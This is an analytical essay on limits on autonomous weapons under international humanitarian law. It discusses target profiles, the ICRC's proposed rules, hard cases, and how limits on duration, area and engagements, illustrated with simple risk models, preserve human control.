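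Article 36 uses landmines to explain the gap between a target profile and the targets a user intends to hit. The target profile of a typical anti-personnel mine is any weight above 10 kilograms, while an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150. The lighter mine is designed for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also set it off. Most people on foot won't set off the heavier mine, but a farmer on a tractor can. Every profile covers both the things the user wants to hit and other things that share their features. Some profiles cover fewer unintended things than others. The acoustic signature of one particular warship, for instance, fits very little else.

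Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon will then miss more of its intended targets and have fewer uses. With a cruder profile it will find more targets, but its users must be more careful about where they send it. Machine-learning software trained on images may react to features that no person would notice, so the objects it wrongly matches may look nothing like the target. A commander cannot guess what those objects are and has to rely on the testers. Article 36 argues that it would be wrong to test a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

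Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the decision concerned. With the Harpy, people make the legal decision before launch and leave all or part of the other tasks to the weapon. The by-nature rule makes the legal decision safer, but it helps with the final confirmation only to the extent that military equipment is easier to recognise.

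Someone must also decide how close a match has to be. Military manuals differ on how certain an attacker must be about a target. According to Sari, the test in Norway's manual is whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while those of France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Software needs a numerical threshold, and there is no obvious way to derive one from these standards. Sari doubts that any fixed threshold could be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a mistake would create. An officer can insist on more certainty next to a school than in a forest, but a weapon with a single threshold applies the same one in both places.

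According to SIPRI (2023), states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to inform and carry out parts of these judgements, but only within limits. Participants in a SIPRI workshop said one reason for limits is that some rules require decisions based on context, which nobody can translate into technical indicators. Recognising surrender is an example. Identifying an object as a T-72 is much easier, and the by-nature rule is meant to confine weapons to judgements of that kind.

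### Five hard cases

Neither of the ICRC's proposed rules would exclude a tank whose crew is surrendering, because the tank is military by nature and its profile represents a vehicle. Once the crew has stopped, opened the hatches and started waving a cloth, the law protects them and a strike would probably kill them, but the tank's outline and heat have hardly changed. Engineers could limit the weapon to tanks that are moving or firing. That would spare some crews, but the weapon would also ignore every tank lying in ambush. Without such a limit, the crew's safety depends on a supervisor stopping the attack or the commander anticipating the surrender. Under the ICRC's test of foreseeable changes, a commander who knew that an enemy brigade was collapsing would have to take mass surrender into account.

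A pickup with a machine gun bolted to its bed is hard to classify. The ICRC includes enemy weapons among objects that are military by nature, which covers the gun, but the pickup is a civilian model and its owner could remove the gun in an afternoon. Lawyers might disagree about whether the whole is a weapon system or a civilian vehicle in military use. If it is a weapon system, the target profile has to detect the gun, since a profile of the pickup would fit thousands of others. From above, a gun could resemble a ladder or a load of pipes. If it is a civilian vehicle in military use, states could not use autonomous weapons against irregular forces that fight from pickups, but could use them against armies with tanks. States that fight such forces may consider that unfair, although they could still attack any pickup that a person had identified.

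Radars can serve civilians and soldiers at once. A civilian air-traffic radar that also feeds data to an air-defence network is a military objective only by use, so the by-nature rule would put it off limits. A military radar that also guides airliners would probably still count as military by nature, although the two do the same work. The emissions that a Harpy searches for identify the type of radar but not who receives its data, so the people who compile its library would need to leave out any type that civilian airports also operate. Even then, the loss of a military radar might endanger airliners, and attackers have to include such foreseeable indirect harm when they assess proportionality.

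Medical vehicles are harder for the by-nature rule, because armies often build ambulances on the chassis of armoured personnel carriers. The ICRC lists these carriers among typical military objectives by nature. The law protects the ambulance, but a profile based on shape and engine heat may fit both. Some participants in the international debate have suggested a second profile that would call off the attack if the weapon detected a medical emblem. Article 36 objects that this makes protected people responsible for identifying themselves, and that it could undermine the emblem if fighters learned that a red cross stops certain weapons. The check would also fail if mud covered the emblem or a heat sensor could not detect it. These are good reasons not to rely on the emblem alone, but weaker reasons to leave the check out of a weapon that an army will use anyway.

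The objection to autonomous attacks on crewed warships is moral rather than technical. The ban would protect one soldier walking across a field but allow an autonomous torpedo to sink a ship with 200 sailors aboard. That is hard to defend if the ban rests on the idea that a machine should not select people for death. Article 36 distinguishes between profiling people and harming them by attacking something else, but the sailors might not see much difference. The legal argument for allowing such attacks is stronger. Sailors on a warship share its exposure to attack, and a warship is difficult to confuse with anything civilian and cannot quickly be converted to civilian use. However, it can surrender, traditionally by lowering its flag, and its acoustic signature would not reveal that. Both the ban and the by-nature rule would permit the attack, so prohibiting it would require a different rule.

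### When the permitted type is "vehicles"

How much a mission list restricts attacks depends on how narrowly it defines each type of target. An order that permits attacks on "vehicles" satisfies a rule that only requires a type of target to be named. It excludes buildings and people on foot, but not buses, pickups or ambulances.

Suppose 40 vehicles are in an area: 4 enemy tanks, 2 enemy army lorries, 1 military ambulance, 1 civilian bulldozer, and 32 civilian cars and lorries. A weapon that can strike once is equally likely to come across any of them. If the order permits strikes on "vehicles", the weapon has a 15% chance (6 in 40) of striking a lawful target. If the order permits strikes on "tracked vehicles", only the tanks and the bulldozer qualify, and the chance rises to 80%. If it permits strikes on "tanks" and the software never makes a mistake, any strike will be on a tank, but the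 weapon cannot strike either army lorry. In this example, the wording of the order affects the result more than most improvements to the sensor could.

An order to attack "vehicles" would usually be unlawful under existing law in a place with civilian traffic. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against enemy troop carriers if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or to activate a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. The order could be lawful in a stretch of desert where reconnaissance had found only enemy armour. There, the choice of place would protect civilians, and the limit on types would add almost nothing. If the enemy then sent an ambulance to collect its wounded, neither limit would protect it.

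A weapon's target profile can also be broader than the type of target it is meant to attack. A commander might write "enemy tanks" in the order and launch a weapon that homes on the heat of any large engine. The ICRC's August 2026 clause would allow this if it covers only what the commander intends to attack, since tanks are military by nature, but not if it covers whatever the weapon would attack, which includes lorries. The ICRC's December 2025 paper supports the stricter reading, since it makes users responsible for ensuring that whatever triggers a strike is a military objective. To ensure this, a commander needs to know what testers found would trigger the weapon, including bulldozers and ambulances, as well as the target its designers intended.

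## Limits on duration and geographic area

In the desert example, reconnaissance had found only enemy armour, so the choice of place protected civilians far better than limiting the targets to "vehicles" did. That protection lasts only while the reconnaissance is accurate and covers only the area examined. Limits on duration and area keep the weapon within that time and place. The ICRC (2022) asks for them partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack".

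### When the clock starts

A duration limit is the longest time an autonomous weapon may keep selecting and engaging targets without a new human decision. An order that permits attacks "for one hour" is ambiguous because the hour could begin at launch, at the start of the search, or when a person last looked at the area.

For example, a reconnaissance drone photographs a valley at 9:00, and the picture shows no civilians. A crew launches a loitering munition at 9:40, and it reaches the valley and starts to search at 10:10.

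| The hour begins at | It ends at | Time left for searching | Age of the photograph at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last human look (9:00) | 10:00 | none | 1 hour |
| launch (9:40) | 10:40 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| the start of the search (10:10) | 11:10 | 1 hour | 2 hours 10 minutes |

The same order can mean either that the mission is ruled out or that the munition may strike when the photograph is more than two hours old.

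Engineers will find it easier to limit the time since launch or the time spent searching, because the munition can measure both itself. Limiting the time since a person last looked at the area serves the purpose of the limit better, because it measures how old the commander's information is. But it is harder to define what counts as a look. A person who glances at live video of one corner of the valley has not checked the whole valley, and a satellite image may be too coarse to show people.

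The ICRC's December 2025 paper treats a weapon as activated once it no longer needs human intervention to select and engage targets. A munition that flies to its area and begins searching by itself is therefore activated at launch, while one that waits for an operator's signal is activated by that signal. The paper supports this reading with landmine law, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when a soldier lays the mine, before anyone steps on it.

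That settles when the legal duties begin, but a commander could still launch using photographs from the day before. An order would prevent this if it limited both the length of the search and the time between the last full look at the area and the launch of the search. For instance, it could allow a search of 40 minutes and require a full look at the area no more than 20 minutes before the search begins.

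The end of the period needs defining too. A munition that begins its dive one second before the deadline will hit after it, so the order has to say whether the limit applies to the dive or the impact. It also has to say what the weapon does next. The CCW's landmine protocol, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, distinguishes three mechanisms:

- Self-destruction destroys the munition automatically.
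- Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable automatically.
- Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because a component it needs, such as a battery, runs out for good.

The second and third leave explosives lying on the ground. Similarly, an aircraft that runs out of fuel can no longer search but still comes down with its warhead. The ICRC adds that fitting a weapon with such a mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. For example, a commander who knows that a market opens at eight should not rely on a timer set for nine.

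### How knowledge goes out of date

Some of a commander's information about an area goes out of date faster than the rest. Hills don't move and a hospital is usually in the same place a month later, but a camp of displaced families can appear overnight, and traffic changes from minute to minute. What the commander knows about the weapon can also become inaccurate during a mission. The ICRC points out that darkness and weather may affect sensors, so a search that continues past sunset may rely on sensors tested only in daylight.

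A simple model shows why a number of hours means little without a place. Suppose civilian vehicles stop near a certain spot at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that at least one has stopped there within t hours of the last look is

1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

On a country road where a vehicle stops every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one has stopped is about 0.8% after five minutes, 18% after two hours and 91% after a day. On a city street where one stops every two minutes on average, the chance is 92% after five minutes, so the commander then knows roughly as little about the street as about the road after a day.

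In practice, people arrive less randomly than that. Schools let out at fixed hours, and an evacuation order can fill an empty road. A commander can foresee some of these changes and end the mission before they happen. The attack itself causes others, because neighbours and ambulance crews run towards an explosion. If the weapon can strike again, its first strike may have made the commander's information about who is on that street useless.

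Targets move as well. An enemy vehicle that drives at 30 km/h can be anywhere within 5 kilometres after ten minutes, which on open ground is a circle of about 79 square kilometres. After two hours, 12 times as long, the radius is 60 kilometres and the circle covers about 11,300 square kilometres, 144 times the area. Staff with old intelligence will therefore want the weapon to cover a much larger area, which will contain much more that nobody has looked at.

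These differences matter when one rule has to cover very different weapons. A missile might search for five minutes at the end of a half-hour flight, while a sentry gun guards a fence for six months and a naval mine lies in a channel for just as long. The missile has the shortest search, but it acts on information at least half an hour old unless someone updates it in flight. The gun and the mine have both been active for months, but a guard watching the gun's camera knows what is in front of it now, while nobody is watching the channel.

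A time limit counted from activation would treat the gun and the mine alike. If the limit were counted from the last time a person looked, the gun could stay on as long as the guard was watching, but the mine would have to stop almost at once. The second method sorts the three better, although it depends on an honest assessment of whether the guard is watching, because the guard's attention will wander on a quiet night.

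### Earlier rules that set time limits

Diplomats have set numerical time limits for weapons before, including in the 1907 Hague convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. In 1996, Amended Protocol II, which covers landmines but not anti-ship mines, added permitted failure rates.

| Weapon | What starts the clock | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine (1907) | The person who laid it ceases to control it | Harmless after one hour at most |
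| Anchored contact mine (1907) | It breaks loose from its mooring | Harmless at once |
| Torpedo (1907) | It misses its mark | Harmless, with no period stated |
| Anti-personnel mine that artillery or aircraft scatter, or that soldiers lay outside a marked area (1996) | Emplacement | At most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 still work as mines after 120 days |
| Anti-personnel weapon that throws fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees (1996) | Use without a marked and fenced perimeter | 72 hours, close to the unit that placed it, with soldiers keeping civilians out |
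| Anti-vehicle mine that artillery or aircraft scatter (1996) | It no longer serves its military purpose | Stops working as a mine, with no figure, "to the extent feasible" |

The two percentages for scattered anti-personnel mines apply to a design with a backup mechanism. Out of 5,000 mines, up to 500 may outlast the first deadline, but no more than five may still work at the second. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in only 1% of cases, since 10% of 1% is one in a thousand. The drafters assumed that some timers would fail and decided how many failures they would accept. Proposals for autonomous weapons have so far included a requirement for "effective" mechanisms without setting an acceptable failure rate.

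The 1907 rule also sensibly starts the hour for a drifting mine when its users lose control of it, so a mine they still control has no deadline. For anchored mines, the parties promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", and to warn shipowners about the danger zones once surveillance ended. Anchored mines, whose position was known, thus had a vaguer time limit than mines that could drift into a shipping lane.

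Neither treaty is evidence that its time limits are safe. The ICRC says that an overwhelming majority of states found the 1996 restrictions insufficient for anti-personnel mines and chose in 1997 to ban them. A mine that works for 30 days can kill a child who walks past on the second day. The time limits were mainly meant to reduce the danger from mines that were no longer useful. They do not imply that a commander can foresee who will come along a path over the next month, and the ICRC asks for that kind of foresight from someone who activates an autonomous weapon.

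The figures for mines also do not transfer easily to aircraft. A landmine threatens the same few metres throughout its 30 days. A loitering munition flying at 150 km/h passes over 75 kilometres in half an hour, and everything along that path has to be either lawful to strike or unlikely to match its target profile.

The figures also came with exceptions. The 1907 convention binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it, and it let states without suitable mines convert their stocks "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not properly cover modern mines that detonate without contact, though it has influenced customary law. Amended Protocol II let states defer the self-destruction and deactivation standards for older mines by up to nine years.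 Armed forces with large stocks of old mines had a strong interest in such a clause, as those with large stocks of loitering munitions would today.

For autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise and switch off, the ICRC has adopted the wording for scattered anti-vehicle mines almost unchanged. It asks for an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup that ends the weapon's operation when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". It leaves out the qualification "to the extent feasible" and the limits of 30 and 120 days. But a munition cannot detect that an offensive has been called off or that the convoy it was meant to stop has passed. Someone has to estimate before launch how long the purpose will last and set a timer, so the formula still results in a time limit for each mission.

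### What an area limit describes

An area limit marks the space in which the weapon may select and engage targets. According to Automated Decision Research, Finland suggested to the expert group in 2020 that such a limit should include geographical coordinates and environmental conditions. The size of the area is the easiest part to state but often the least informative. An area of 600 square kilometres may be empty steppe or a large city, and a commander can draw an irregular boundary that excludes villages and main roads.

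The boundary in an order may restrict where the weapon flies, where the target must be at the moment of the strike, or where the blast may reach. Suppose the area is a square of open ground 2 kilometres on each side, surrounded by houses, and the warhead's fragments are dangerous at 300 metres. To keep the fragments inside the square, the targets must be at least 300 metres from the edge. This shrinks the usable square to 1.4 kilometres on each side, about half the original area.

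An area limit restricts where a weapon may strike, but the harm can extend further. The ICRC sets no limit of distance or time on the foreseeable indirect harm that commanders must count in a proportionality assessment. If a strike inside the permitted area damages a substation and cuts the power to a hospital 10 kilometres outside it, the assessment must include the harm from that power cut.

Landmine law instead uses a boundary marked on the ground. Under Amended Protocol II, soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines that lack self-destruction and self-deactivation features only inside a marked perimeter, which they must monitor and protect with a fence or other means to keep civilians out. The marking must be visible to anyone about to enter. Warning signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, and measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres if triangular or 15 centimetres on each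 side if square. The army must clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over responsibility. If an enemy attack drives it out, these duties lapse until it regains the ground.

That perimeter keeps people away from the weapon, whereas the area set in a loitering munition's software keeps the weapon away from people outside that area but does not protect those inside. People on the ground cannot see the area's edges, and it will often cover territory that the attacker does not hold and cannot fence. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers to "a defined perimeter" without specifying which kind, and coordinates alone would satisfy the wording.

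Under the protocol, a fence can replace a time limit because both address the risk that information about who is inside an area will become outdated. If soldiers keep civilians out, information about whether civilians are inside stays accurate. Coordinates alone do not keep civilians out, so an autonomous weapon in an unfenced area defined by coordinates needs a short time limit much more than a mine behind a guarded fence does.

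### Why an approved area is not a target

A commander who approves an area for an autonomous weapon decides only where the weapon may search. The principle of distinction still applies to everything it finds there. Dinstein notes in *Legitimate Military Objectives* that the International Court of Justice called that principle "intransgressible", so an internal order cannot set it aside.

A piece of land, such as the hill in the ICRC's example, can itself be a military objective. A farmhouse on the hill is still a civilian object, and damage to it counts as incidental harm. The hill's status depends on its military value at the time, and a quiet valley does not gain such value because a commander draws a box around it to make a search easier.

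Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. If a town contains a barracks, a munitions depot and a command post, with housing between them, an attacker must aim at each of the three rather than bomb the whole town as one large target. The Protocol does not specify how far apart objectives must be to count as "clearly separated".

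Amended Protocol II repeats, for mines, the rule against treating a whole town as a single military objective. An army may not scatter mines across a town on the ground that the town as a whole is military. Like a munition that flies over houses and dives onto a radar, mines wait for something to set them off and do not destroy everything around them. States have therefore already applied the rule to weapons that are triggered one at a time. The comparison is imperfect, since a mine endangers anyone who treads on it, while a radar-seeking munition does not react to most of what it passes. The munition becomes more like a mine as its target profile broadens.

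The rule is also a reason not to judge several strikes in a single proportionality assessment. For example, a town might contain three enemy radars, two in abandoned yards and one beside an occupied school. A commander who makes one assessment for the whole town may weigh the expected deaths at the school against the advantage of destroying all three radars, and conclude that the attack is proportionate. If the commander assesses each strike separately, the one beside the school may well be excessive. Under the single assessment, the munition could identify every radar correctly and still carry out an unlawful attack.

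The ICRC accepts that radars may form part of one air-defence system, and that an attacker can weigh the military advantage of hitting each one in light of the attack as a whole. But it insists that the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. An order to hit air-defence radars "wherever they appear until further notice" has no such limits, so the commander could always justify the next strike by pointing to a campaign that never ends.

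### A ship, open water and a town

A ship's close-in gun protects a circle that moves with the ship. If the circle has a radius of 5 kilometres, it covers 79 square kilometres at any moment. At 20 knots the ship travels 37 kilometres in an hour, and the circle sweeps over about 450 square kilometres. A captain who checks only the water and sky around the ship when activating the gun has examined less than a fifth of that area.

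Far out at sea this is rarely a problem, because the crew keep watching their radar and the gun targets fast objects heading towards the ship. It becomes a problem in a narrow strait or near an airport. A limit in hours would work poorly here, because the crew may need the gun all night, and the tenth hour is no more dangerous than the first if someone is still paying attention. The captain would do better to allow automatic fire only while there is a threat and an operator at the console, and to list the waters where the gun must be off. A short time limit can still help. For example, permission could expire at each change of watch, so that the next officer has to check the situation before renewing it.

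Now take the box of 20 by 30 kilometres, the two hours and the radar-seeking munition from the earlier order, and move them to open water, where the munition is to search for the radars of warships. The last look shows no civilian vessels inside. A fishing boat doing 10 knots can travel 37 kilometres in two hours, however, so the commander also has to know about boats that far beyond the edges. For a box of area A and perimeter P, with a boat that can travel a distance d before the limit expires, the area to survey is

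A + Pd + πd²

With A = 600 square kilometres, P = 100 kilometres and d = 37 kilometres, the result is about 8,600 square kilometres, fourteen times the size of the box. A half-hour limit reduces it to about 1,800 square kilometres. This is a cautious estimate, because most boats will be heading elsewhere, and one that enters is in danger only if it comes close to a warship or if its own radar resembles one in the munition's library. Two hours may be reasonable in remote waters, but near a fishing ground the shorter limit makes the survey manageable.

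Over a town, the same calculation allows almost no time for a search. A person walking at 5 km/h covers more than 80 metres in a minute, so someone who was safely round the corner at the last look can by then be standing beside a radar truck. A time limit short enough to keep that look valid would be too short for most searches. With a limit that short, an operator who can see the whole street might as well choose the radar and fire at it without an autonomous search.

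The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians would exclude nearly every town, with exceptions such as a district that its residents left weeks ago and that drones have watched since. Existing law is less strict, but a commander relying on it would still have to justify the worst strike the munition could make anywhere in its permitted area, which is usually impossible in a town full of people.

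### A drone that loses its position

An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position. Suppose a drone is searching 500 metres inside its boundary, with a village on the other side, when jamming cuts off satellite navigation. It falls back on inertial sensors, which estimate its position from its own movements and become less accurate with time. If the error grows by 2 kilometres per hour, it reaches 500 metres after fifteen minutes, and the drone may then have crossed the boundary even if it has been steering to keep its distance.

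Designers can allow for uncertainty about a drone's position by having the software shrink the permitted area as the uncertainty grows, and block attacks once the drone's possible positions include somewhere outside the area. This also prevents some lawful strikes near the edge, where the drone may have been inside the area. False navigation signals are more dangerous than missing ones, because a drone that receives them may calculate that it is in the middle of the permitted area while it circles over a village outside it. To detect the error, the drone needs a second source of position data, such as a camera system that compares the ground with a stored map.

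Deciding what the drone should do next is harder. Self-destruction over a village may cause the harm that the boundary was meant to prevent. Returning to the centre of the box is better if the drone can still determine the direction. The time limit offers some protection in either case, since an onboard clock does not need a satellite signal. With ten minutes left, a drone flying at 120 km/h can stray no more than 20 kilometres before it must stop attacking. The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon will react to spoofing and other countermeasures. A commander who does not know what the drone does when its navigation fails cannot rely on the boundary.

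### Whether a treaty should contain figures

The ICRC's proposals, the expert group's December 2025 draft and the state positions that Automated Decision Research quoted in 2023 contain no general maximum in hours or square kilometres. Palestine asked for "short periods of time", and the Netherlands wanted limits that could vary with the situation and context.

The cases above show the practical problem with a single maximum duration. A limit short enough to be safe in a street would prohibit harmless missions at sea, and one long enough for the sea would permit dangerous missions in the street. A single maximum area has the same problem. Speed also complicates time limits, since a fast aircraft can search in ten minutes what takes a slow one an hour.

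Armed forces might also object that a published time limit helps the enemy. If the law capped every search at two hours, a radar crew could switch off its radar for two hours. The objection has some merit, but an enemy can often estimate a munition's endurance anyway, and would still not know when the search had begun.

Disagreement about the existing law is probably a greater obstacle. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) draws on earlier studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which found that states may not be ready to agree on a single interpretation of how IHL applies to these weapons, but that there was significant interest in concrete measures for compliance. The compendium supplies scenarios on land, at sea and in the air that governments can use to test their doctrine and rules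 of engagement, and it deliberately draws no legal conclusions. Officers from several countries could use such exercises to set a time and an area for the same mission and then compare their answers. If they all chose between twenty and forty minutes, a common figure for that kind of mission would look realistic. If the answers ran from five minutes to a day, states that accepted the word "short" in a treaty would still disagree about how long that is.

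The argument for numerical limits is that words such as "short" can be interpreted too loosely. A military lawyer could call twelve hours "short" for a weapon that can fly for thirty, and an investigator would have no standard for disputing the claim. Numbers are also easier to teach and check. However, people may treat a maximum as permission. Under a 24-hour limit, an order for 20 hours might receive little scrutiny even where 20 minutes would have been too long.

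On balance, a single worldwide maximum for duration or area would do little good. The landmine rules seem a more useful model because they set each figure for a particular kind of weapon and the conditions in which soldiers use it. A technical annex could do the same for autonomous weapons, with a strict limit for unsupervised weapons over land where civilians may be present and a looser one for remote seas. The main text could require every order to state its own time limit and area, and how recently a person must have observed that area. States could add the observation requirement to their military manuals without waiting for a treaty.

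An annex would also need to set maximum failure rates, and the 10% that the 1996 mine rules allow at the first deadline is too lenient to copy. If six munitions each had a 10% chance of failing to self-destruct on time, and the failures were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would fail. With a backup that met the rules' one-in-a-thousand standard, the chance would be about 0.6%. The rules allow 120 days to reach that standard, but a munition that searched for two hours would have to reach it almost as soon as the two hours ended.

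## How the limits combine, and what keeps them in force

Six munitions can strike six times even if each stops on time and stays inside its area, and a single drone carrying six small bombs can do the same. The proposals therefore include a fourth limit, on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out before a person has to make a new decision.

### Counting engagements

Single-use munitions don't need a programmed cap on the number of strikes, because a commander who launches four of them has permitted at most four strikes. A drone with several missiles, or a gun with thousands of rounds, needs a counter to enforce a cap.

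The counter needs a definition of one engagement. The ICRC treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, even if the weapon hits it several times at once. On that basis, a ship's gun that fires a hundred rounds at one missile has carried out one engagement. If the gun misses, checks and fires again, the order has to specify whether that counts as a second engagement. It also has to specify what resets the count, because a cap of four "per activation" allows 24 strikes in an hour if the operator reactivates the weapon every ten minutes.

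Diplomats often use the vaguer word "scale". The ICRC did so in 2021 without mentioning a count, and it used the word the same way in its advocacy paper of August 2026. In its December 2025 paper, it was more specific and asked for limits on the number of strikes in a single operation. In its rolling text of the same month, the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS) used "scale" more broadly, to cover types of target, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. A state that promised only to keep the scale small could launch one drone with forty missiles or forty drones with one missile each. A number is easier to check, but it doesn't measure harm, since one large warhead in a crowded street can kill more people than ten small ones in a field.

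A cap on the number of engagements suits some weapons badly. If eight missiles are flying towards a frigate whose gun may engage only six, the other two could sink the ship. A navy would reasonably let the gun fire until its magazine was empty and rely on the other limits. For a drone that hunts vehicles on land, reaching the cap is usually less dangerous. The operator looks at the results and decides whether to authorise more strikes.

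### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A drone searches for enemy army trucks. Civilian trucks that resemble them are already in the area, at 0.2 per square kilometre, and new ones arrive at a rate of 0.1 per square kilometre per hour. The drone meets each civilian truck once and wrongly attacks 2% of them. For an area of A square kilometres and a search of T hours, the average number of wrong attacks is

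0.02 × A × (0.2 + 0.1T)

| Area | Duration | Civilian trucks met | Wrong attacks, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 1 hour | 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 100 km² | 10 hours | 120 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 3 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10 km² | 10 hours | 12 | 0.24 | 21% |

Area and time multiply each other's effect, but wrong attacks rise more slowly with time than with area. In this example, cutting the area to a tenth cuts wrong attacks to a tenth, while searching for ten times as long only quadruples them, because the trucks present at the start count once however long the drone stays. Searching the small area for ten hours would therefore cause fewer wrong attacks than searching the large one for one hour. A commander who wanted an average of no more than 0.1 wrong attacks could search about 17 square kilometres for one hour, or about 4 for ten hours.

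The permitted type of target determines how many lookalikes there are. If the order permitted attacks on tracked rocket launchers instead of trucks, the lookalikes might be tracked excavators, which are a twentieth as dense in the area and arrive a twentieth as often. With the same 2% error rate, a ten-hour search over 100 square kilometres would produce an average of 0.12 wrong attacks instead of 2.4. That is a bigger reduction than cutting the search for trucks from ten hours to one would achieve.

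A commander can use these averages to compare missions, but they don't establish how much risk the law allows. A 45% chance of striking a civilian truck seems too high under the ICRC's test for indiscriminate attacks. However, the ICRC gives no figure below which the risk would be acceptable, so lawyers could still disagree about whether a 6% chance is acceptable.

A cap on engagements works differently from the other limits. Suppose that without a cap the drone would attack twelve trucks, nine enemy and three civilian, in random order. With a cap of four, it would on average destroy three enemy trucks and one civilian truck. A quarter of its strikes would still hit civilian trucks, because a cap does not improve the drone's recognition, and the enemy would keep six trucks it would otherwise have lost. But the drone could never destroy more than four civilian trucks, even if the 2% estimate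 were badly wrong. If the software mistook half of all civilian trucks for army ones, the ten-hour search of the large area would produce about 60 wrong attacks without a cap, given enough ammunition.

### When mistakes cluster

The last column of the table assumes that each civilian truck carries an independent 2% risk of being attacked by mistake. Real mistakes are likely to cluster, because whatever causes one, such as a low sun or a local model of truck missing from the software's training images, can cause another a minute later. In an extreme case, the drone would make no mistakes on 98% of its missions and attack every civilian truck it met on the other 2%. The average for one hour over 100 square kilometres would still be 0.6 civilian trucks, but most missions would destroy none and an occasional one would destroy 30. Forty missions in a row would have a 45% chance of passing without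 a mistake, so experience would give little warning.

A cap is far more useful when mistakes cluster. If mistakes are independent, the one-hour mission has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing more than four, so a cap of four almost never makes a difference. If they cluster, the same cap reduces the worst mission from 30 wrong attacks to four. Anyone who approves many strikes at once therefore needs to know how mistakes are distributed as well as how many to expect on average.

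The average for one weapon also doesn't hold when several search the same area. Three drones that search the same 100 square kilometres for an hour without communicating, and whose errors are independent, will wrongly attack about 1.8 trucks on average, compared with 0.6 for one drone. If they run the same software and react to the same features, they will tend to choose the same trucks. They may destroy fewer trucks in total, but the second drone could strike while people are pulling the driver out of the wreck.

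Linking the drones may not solve the problem. If one drone passes on "enemy truck" as an established fact, the second drone's agreement is not an independent check. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari describes networks in which the component that finds a target, the one that validates it and the one that strikes may change with the circumstances. A limit on a single drone would not cover all of such a system, so the order has to limit the whole group.

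A group limit is harder to enforce when communications fail. Suppose three drones share a cap of six strikes and report each strike by radio. If the enemy jams the radio at the start, no drone can count the others' strikes, and if each drone can still make six, the group could make 18. The commander can prevent this by allotting each drone two strikes before launch, but then one drone may find nothing to attack while another runs out of strikes near a column of enemy trucks.

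### Hardware, settings and orders

Some limits are part of a weapon's construction. A battery that lasts 40 minutes ends the search after 40 minutes, even if the order allows a longer one. A manufacturer can also lock a maximum duration or number of strikes into software that crews cannot change. These limits still work if the crew is careless or the radio fails, but nobody can adapt them to a particular location.

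Crews enter other limits before each mission, such as the corners of the area, the finishing time and the permitted types of target. They can adapt these settings to the terrain, but a typing error can make a limit ineffective. In the example, a crew that entered 100 square kilometres instead of the 10 ordered would multiply the expected number of wrong attacks by ten. A second person can check the entries, and the software can reject any value above a locked maximum.

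Orders and rules of engagement (the instructions on when troops may use force) can cover conditions that the weapon's sensors do not measure. A commander might order the operator to end the search if a ceasefire begins or if refugees enter the search area. Such an order is useful only while the operator can find out what has happened and still communicate with the weapon.

In January 2021 General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, said that operators might be unable to supervise weapons such as drone swarms where the enemy heavily disrupted communications (Defense One, 2021). He also doubted that any human could keep up when defending against a drone swarm. Because jamming can cut operators off from a weapon, any limit that has to survive it must be on board before launch, along with instructions for what the weapon should do when it loses contact.

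A weapon that loses contact with its operator can be programmed to stop attacking or to carry on, and both options have drawbacks. If it stops, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it carries on, the operator can no longer veto a strike, and nobody can call it off if a ceasefire begins. An armed force could instead load a second, tighter set of limits that takes effect when contact is lost, for example a single strike, within ten minutes and in the middle of the area. The rolling text of December 2025 did not settle the matter. Under it, states were to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon had a mechanism to destroy or disable itself, so a munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio would have qualified.

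### Stopping a weapon from changing its own limits

A limit is of little use if the weapon can change it. Under the same draft, states should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft does not define mission parameters, but they probably include the types of target, area, duration and number of engagements. The weapon could still choose its own route within these limits, and Türkiye reads the corresponding paragraph of the September 2026 report as also allowing autonomous self-protection.

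Acheson reported objections to the word "significantly" at the chair's consultation in January 2026. The word is a weakness because small changes add up. If a drone enlarged its area by 5% ten times, each step might look insignificant, but the final area would be 63% larger than the one the commander approved.

Deleting the word would create a strict ban on changing parameters, which would stop a drone from shrinking its permitted area when jamming makes its position uncertain. A better rule would let the software tighten a limit at any time, but only a person could loosen one. The software could then end a search early, drop a type of target that it was failing to recognise, or give up its remaining strikes.

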